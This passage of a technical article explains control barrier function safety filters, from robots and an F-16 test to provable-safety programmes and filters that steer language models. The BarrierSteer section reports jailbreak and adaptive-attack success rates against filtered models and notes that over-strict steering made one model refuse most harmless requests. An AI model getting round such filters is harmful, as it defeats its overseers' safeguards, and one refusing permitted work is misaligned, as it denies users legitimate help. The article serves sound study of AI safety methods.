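The method worked on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole and must stay within 0.2 m of the centre. With ρ at 0.0009, the barrier value h stayed positive and there were no violations in three training runs, while an unfiltered policy with about the same reward was in violation 23% of the time. However, the lowest h was about 1.9, although a cart inside those limits is never more than 0.2 m from the nearer one. The safety cost per episode was also 9.6 both with and without the filter. Both results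 would make sense if the filter used a wider limit than the benchmark, but the lack of violations would then be much weaker evidence that the filter kept the cart within 0.2 m.

Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots with a speed limit. Their lowest barrier values were about −7.8 and −18.8, respectively, and did not improve over training. The margin ρ was large (0.698 for Walker and 1.782 for HalfCheetah) because a linear model cannot follow the sudden changes in speed when a foot hits the ground. If HalfCheetah has h = 1, the condition requires a predicted h of about 1.9 one step later. The motors cannot produce that large a change in one step, so the program uses slack.

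Kushwaha and Biron call the filter "structurally inactive" on these robots and add that once h is far below zero, the right side of the condition turns negative and any command satisfies it. This second claim seems wrong, because at h = −18.8 the condition requires a predicted h of at least −0.1 at the next step, which is even further out of reach. The large slack rates they report fit this reading better. Either way, the filter has no useful correction to make, and an engineer can predict this before training starts by comparing ρ with the values h normally takes.

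A small ρ does not prove safety. It is estimated from random movements, but a trained policy visits other states. It also leaves out the worst 5% of errors. For the margin to hold throughout a 1,000-step episode with two barriers at 98% confidence, it would have to hold in 99.999% of individual cases, and 2,000 samples are too few to establish that.

Violations fell from 78% of steps to 37% on Walker and from 98% to 83% on HalfCheetah. The paper attributes HalfCheetah's 70% loss of reward to a training penalty that discouraged high speed even where the filter achieved nothing, and the same penalty may explain the drop in violations. A method with an adjustable penalty and no filter had violations in only 3% of steps on Walker and earned slightly more reward. With a stricter barrier setting, Walker's violation rate was only 7%, but the filter overrode the policy in 85% of steps and the robot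 barely learned to walk, so a low violation rate can simply reflect a failure to do the task.

### Fourteen tests on a fighter jet

The filter that Singletary and colleagues built from a backup turn and a blend of commands flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. They published the results in March 2026 and describe the filter as the first barrier-based controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The lead author, Andrew Singletary, is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which sells such filters.

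The nominal controller was a human pilot, not a learned policy, although the aircraft can also fly under AI control. Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards a virtual fence while the filter, with almost full control, kept the aircraft flying parallel to it. A ten-minute test combined the fence, the altitude floor and limits on g-force.

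The tests also exposed some weaknesses. The software enforced the g-force limit, 0.2 to 4 g, by clamping the command to that range instead of using a barrier, because in the model the aircraft's response lags behind the command and never overshoots it. The real aircraft overshot by fractions of a g. This is the same kind of error as the worn brakes, with a much milder result, and a safety margin on the command would have absorbed it. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, so a success does not mean that every limit held exactly.

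Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. Giving the filter more authority would have damped this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The filter also intervened rather early as the aircraft approached the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. None of the barriers covered this danger because the model left out changes in airspeed.

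The flights are good evidence that the filter works on a fast machine with a simplified model, but they did not test it with a neural network, and it is uncertain how much of this carries over to a learned policy. The proof makes only a mild assumption about the incoming commands, that they do not jump as the state changes, and a pilot trying to break the limits is in some ways a harsher test than a policy trying to do its task. But a policy can change its commands much faster than a pilot can, and it may respond to the filter's corrections in ways no pilot would.

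### Safe but stuck

A filter can keep a machine safe but stop it from ever finishing its task. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed this in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, using a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity and a single round obstacle. The goal is at the origin, and the obstacle, with a radius of 1.5, is centred three units above it. When the point reaches the top of the obstacle, the controller directs it straight down, but the barrier condition removes the downward motion and the point stops there.

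In this example, the point returns to the top of the obstacle after a small nudge, because the controller's sideways pull towards the centre line is six times as strong as its vertical pull. Just off the top, the curve of the obstacle pushes the point outwards with a strength of 3 per unit of displacement, while the controller pulls it back with a strength of 6. The point can end up stuck there even if it starts well away from the obstacle. If the pull towards the goal were equal in every direction, the slightest nudge would send the point round the side.

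*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) worked out where such resting points lie for the general dynamics model x' = f(x) + g(x)u. A more recent remedy is to tune the controller and filter together. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulated many runs and adjusted the controller's gains, the constant α and the filter's weighting of different corrections so that more runs ended at the goal. In a scene with five obstacles, the machine had been getting trapped at three resting points. After tuning, resting points still existed, but all were unstable, and every simulated run reached the goal.

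With a single obstacle, the best possible result is one unstable resting point, because of the shape of the space around the obstacle. Chen and colleagues' theory covers linear systems with linear controllers, and their tests use a point moving in a plane. For a neural policy on a real robot, the practical defence is still to watch for stalls. These were the only failures left when the robot arm lifted its bag of sweets.

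### Signs of failure

An operator can look for the following signs:

- If no allowed command meets the barrier condition, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible or uses slack. Either should trigger an alarm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.
- If the machine is stuck at an unwanted resting point, it stands still with h near zero while the policy keeps asking it to move.
- If the dynamics model is wrong, the measured h falls faster than the model predicts. On the F-16 this showed as a small overshoot, but with the weak brakes the sign came too late to help.
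- If perception is wrong, there may be no sign at all. A filter that misses an obstacle computes a healthy h from the same faulty data, so only a separate sensor or a later check can expose the mistake.

### Certification

Functional-safety standards require manufacturers of cars and industrial machines to identify hazards, reduce the risk to an accepted level and document the evidence that their control systems are safe enough. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to road vehicles. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) examines where filters fit into such standards. Newer guidance on AI, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, calls for supervising logic that keeps an AI component within set limits, possibly with a backup that uses no AI, and a safety filter closely matches that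 description.

They express risk as the product of four quantities: how often the system behaves hazardously, how likely this is to cause a critical event, how likely that event is to be uncontrollable, and how likely an uncontrollable event is to cause severe harm. A filter mainly reduces the third. As an invented example, suppose a policy errs once in 100 hours, one error in ten becomes critical, half of those are uncontrollable, and a fifth of those cause severe harm. The policy then causes one severe accident per 10,000 hours. A filter that cuts the uncontrollable share from 50% to 0.5% reduces this to one per million hours.

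In theory the share falls to zero, but Hess and colleagues point out that this requires complete knowledge of the disturbances and perfect measurements. In practice, the manufacturer therefore has to justify some figure above zero, with evidence about sensors, hidden objects and model error. The filter also does not identify hazards, as the F-16's loss of speed illustrates. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing because one proof can cover a class of situations, but nobody has yet measured the reduction. Certifying the safe set may take as much work as validating the controller. A robot like the G1 in CBF-RL, which runs without its filter after training, has no separate safety component to certify, so its manufacturer would have to validate the neural network directly.

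## Judging what barrier functions offer to provable safety for AI

A barrier filter can provide a proof about a machine whose controller nobody understands. Some AI researchers want such proofs for AI systems in general, including systems that diagnose patients or manage a power grid. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a plan for getting them. They argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

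### Three parts and their counterparts in a filter

A *guaranteed safe* AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a reliable upper bound on the probability that it does not.

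The filter for the vehicle at the wall has all three parts. Its world model is the dynamics model, including the limit on braking. Its specification is the half-metre limit, which the engineer tightens to h ≥ 0. The verifier has to prove that some allowed command meets the barrier condition in every state where h ≥ 0. This takes one line of algebra for the wall and a branch-and-bound search for a neural CBF. The proof does not involve the policy, which the proposal allows because its guarantee covers the AI together with the hardware and software around it.

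Dalrymple and colleagues do not name barrier functions when they set out the three parts, but one of their examples of specifications that engineers already write is a guarantee that a controller will keep a robot or drone in a safe region. Their sketch of a self-driving car also resembles a filter with a backup controller. Monitors check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system enforces a smaller set of rules.

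The paper grades each part on a scale that starts at zero. By its definitions, a specification that sets a minimum distance to a wall is level 3 out of 7, because the property is limited and easy to formalise. A sound proof puts the verifier at level 9 or above out of 10. Barrier filters therefore rate very well on the strength of the proof but much lower on how much of safety it covers.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

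The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59m to a programme based on similar ideas. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" for AI systems. AI models would help experts write a world model and a specification, then search for a proof that a given system meets the specification. The system would go into use only after a simple, formally verified program had checked the proof. In one example specification, the system must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The thesis lists barrier certificates among the kinds of proof to be expressed in one common language.

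Like a safety filter, the gatekeeper stands between an untrusted AI and the world and relies on a mathematical model. But it checks a whole system before deployment, while a filter checks each command as the machine runs and replaces unsafe ones. The gatekeeper may therefore need a proof about the neural network itself, and the thesis included a plan to train networks that are easier to verify. A filter needs no such proof, provided a safe command is always available. A gatekeeper could also approve a policy and its filter as a single system.

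In the thesis, ARIA planned to answer three objections by demonstration: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that provably safe AI could not compete economically, and that nobody would use it. To answer the economic objection, ARIA planned to fund a learned controller with proven safety limits that would outperform uncertified controllers in simulation. ARIA cancelled this part of the programme, the closest to barrier filters, in late 2025.

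In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a 28 November interview, Dalrymple says AI had advanced faster than expected. A team dedicated to developing the necessary machine-learning capabilities seemed much less valuable, because many of those capabilities would probably arrive without it. ARIA moved the £18m set aside for this work to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical systems, such as machines and infrastructure controlled by software, and made cybersecurity its main application.

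Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as programme director. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, eight projects are now sharing £22m to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

Barrier functions remain in the plan. Ammann lists them among the certificates the tools should support, and describes a possible system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, certified as a whole. The existing cyber-physical projects will run to their scheduled end. But the programme finishes at the end of 2027, and its main demonstrations are now in cybersecurity, so it probably won't settle whether certified learned controllers can compete with uncertified ones.

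### Filtering text one token at a time

Control engineers have also applied barrier functions directly to language models. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a review of this work, treats the language model as the "plant", the engineers' term for the system being controlled.

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the text so far as the state. The dynamics consist of adding one token, which is a word or part of a word. This dynamics model is exact, so it has no equivalent of the worn brakes. The function h comes from a sentiment classifier, and equals the text's positive score minus the larger of its negative and neutral scores. Before the language model picks a token, the filter removes every candidate that fails this condition:

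h(text with the token added) ≥ γ·h(text)

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1. If the text has h = 0.5 and γ is 0.8, a token that lowers h to 0.45 is acceptable, but one that lowers it to 0.3 is not, even though the text would still count as positive. The filter then scales up the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1.

Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, no smaller change would exclude all the failing tokens. A text that starts with h ≥ 0 stays there as long as at least one token always passes. Training a classifier on sentiment does not ensure that one will, so h is not necessarily a valid CBF. The guarantee is weaker for a text that starts with h below zero. From h = −0.5, the next token only has to raise h to −0.4, and the condition never forces h to reach zero.

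The filter was built with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and set to produce positive text. The classifier learned from complete texts, so it may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". The filter can also reject an opening that would have turned out well, so it was extended to look several tokens ahead. *RBCBF*, a more recent method, can instead return to an earlier point in the text and correct the model's choices from there.

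### Steering the model from inside

Other filters act inside the network, before it has chosen a token. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) treats the list of token vectors as the state and the network's layers as time. The controller can steer only the first token's vector. A classifier computes a toxicity score from the last token's vector, which determines the next token. The barrier is h = γ − (toxicity score), where γ is here the highest acceptable score.

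As with the distance to the wall, the command does not appear in h', because the first token affects the last one only through the network. Silvestre and colleagues therefore differentiate h twice, which works if the command has no limits. They prove that for almost all values of the network's attention weights, nearly any smooth score can then serve as a barrier, as long as there is always some direction in which it changes. The proof would also work for a score that measured politeness, so it is no evidence that the score measures toxicity.

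In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) use the same state and dynamics but keep h above a fixed margin instead of zero. Their filter uses a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that grows without limit as h approaches the margin. They prove that h never falls below the lower of its starting value and a chosen target level, as long as the state stays in a region where the controller can influence the score. They say the result applies to an idealised network and its score, not to a deployed language model.

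The simulation used a network of only two tokens, each a point on a circle. It ran 150 trials with the new filter and with the earlier one, using a margin of 0.1 and a target of 0.3. No trial crossed the toxicity threshold with either filter, and the new filter raised the median closest approach from 0.08 to 0.34. However, 1.3% of the new filter's trials breached the margin, probably because the simulation updates the command in discrete steps, while the proof assumes continuous updates.

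The new filter also used 56 times as much control effort, which would matter in a system with limits on its commands. When an adversary disturbed the command slightly, 18% of trials crossed the threshold with the new filter, compared with 55% with the earlier one. With a disturbance twice as large, the figures were 65% and 78%.

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested its method, BarrierSteer, on real language models. The state is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for the current token. The dynamics model is x' = u, so the filter can move this state in any direction. The barrier is a small neural network trained to separate states that occur in safe responses from those that occur in unsafe ones. Its training has no term for the barrier condition, the third term in the neural CBF training described earlier. That term is hardly needed when x' =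 u and commands are unlimited, because any smooth function then meets the condition wherever its gradient is not zero.

When the classifier scores a state as unsafe, the filter makes the smallest correction that meets the barrier condition. Tran and colleagues prove that the correction moves the state towards the learned safe set, provided x' = u is a good approximation over one step. In their main tests, α was 0.01, so the condition required the score to recover only about 1% of its shortfall per token. Therefore, the theorem alone does not explain how well the method worked.

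They tested four small open models on harmful requests that were not in the training data. The nine known attack methods had also supplied the training data, while the adaptive attack was new and optimised its prompts against the protected model. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Known attacks, no filter | Known attacks, filter | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, filter |
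|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The filter stopped nearly all the known attacks, but the results against the adaptive attack were uneven, and Gemma's also varied widely between runs. Scores on general-knowledge questions barely changed. On school mathematics, Qwen's score fell from 25% to 13%, while the other three models lost little or nothing.

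Raising α to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success on Qwen to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 29%, and its general-knowledge score fell from 56% to 38%. This is similar to the robot that never spills its sweets because it has stopped moving. (A larger α makes this filter stricter, whereas at the wall it delayed intervention. The reason is that BarrierSteer acts when h is already negative, where α sets how fast h must recover.)

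### A proof about a score

In all of these filters, h is a classifier's output, so the proofs apply to the classifier's score and not to harm itself. The barrier for the wall also depends on measurements, but anyone can check the half-metre limit with a tape measure, and no comparable instrument exists for harmful text. In the BarrierSteer tests, another classifier labelled which responses were harmful.

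Singh and colleagues show what closing such a gap requires. Their method needs a smooth classifier, so a user whose classifier isn't smooth has to train a smooth substitute. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute guarantees a margin of 0.07 on the original. Extending this argument to harm itself would require a similar limit on the difference between the classifier's score and the true harm, but nobody has a formula for true harm.

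The errors are also unlikely to be random. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute measure of harm can work well in normal situations and fail once something optimises against it. The adaptive attack optimises in this way. Its successes could mean that the classifier scored harmful text as safe, or that the steering failed to change what the model wrote. The published rates do not distinguish between these two failures, and better control theory could fix only the second.

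An exact dynamics model for text does not solve the problem either, because it covers only the text. Whether advice harms someone depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the world, a verifier can check only a system's outputs, not their consequences. Filters like BarrierSteer may still be worth using, but the argument for them depends on measured success rates, as it does for any other content filter.

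### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics could object that the world is too complex for a sufficiently accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof covering n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee falls to about 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and practically zero after 10,000. A filter that runs 100 times a second reaches 1,000 steps in ten seconds. To keep the guarantee at 99% for an hour at that rate, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 million.

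The real probability may be much better than this. The formula treats every model error as a possible accident, although some errors, such as leaving out air drag, are harmless. Errors also tend to occur together. If one vehicle in a thousand has worn brakes and the model is otherwise right, the guarantee holds for 99.9% of vehicles however long they drive. But someone still has to estimate ε, and measuring rare errors takes an enormous amount of data.

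Another reply is that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models of the world are possible. This argument seems weaker, because a planner only needs a model that is accurate for the plan it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The planner's model could also be inside a neural network, where nobody can inspect it.

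People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow for a whole range of human behaviour, and that the verifier should prove safety for all of it. Suppose a person replaces the wall and may walk towards the vehicle at up to 1.5 m/s. At 4 m/s the vehicle takes 2 seconds to stop, during which the person can cover 3 m, so it has to start braking 7.5 m away instead of 4.5 m. The person can still walk up to the stationary vehicle, which braking cannot prevent. The engineer would have to change the specification, perhaps to require only that the vehicle stands still whenever someone is within half a metre.

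Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strength of barrier filters. A mechanic can test whether the brakes deliver 2 m/s², and engineers learned from the F-16's overshoots which assumption about the aircraft's response was wrong. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and nobody knows how to write down all the assumptions that matter for a system that advises millions of people.

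### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague concept and that people will disagree about borderline cases. They propose starting with tasks that avoid the problem, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also recommend writing specifications for whole systems instead of for their components. An engineer can formally define a collision, for example, but nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image.

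Another option is a cautious specification that rules out some harmless behaviour along with the harmful. This is the same trade-off as assuming weak brakes, which works for a vehicle because slowing down early does little harm. For a chatbot, a cautious specification could mean refusing most harmless requests, as happened with Qwen under strong steering.

They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what a system should do. That is true of training with a reward, but human reviewers can recognise a harm that nobody defined in advance. Their judgement carries no guarantee, but a formal guarantee does not cover dangers missing from the specification, such as the F-16's loss of airspeed.

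AI could help by drafting specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. It could also make proofs much easier to produce. Ammann expects that as this happens, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit carefully. In a barrier filter, these specifications and assumptions include the dynamics model, the command limits and the choice of constraint set, all of which a proof checker takes as given.
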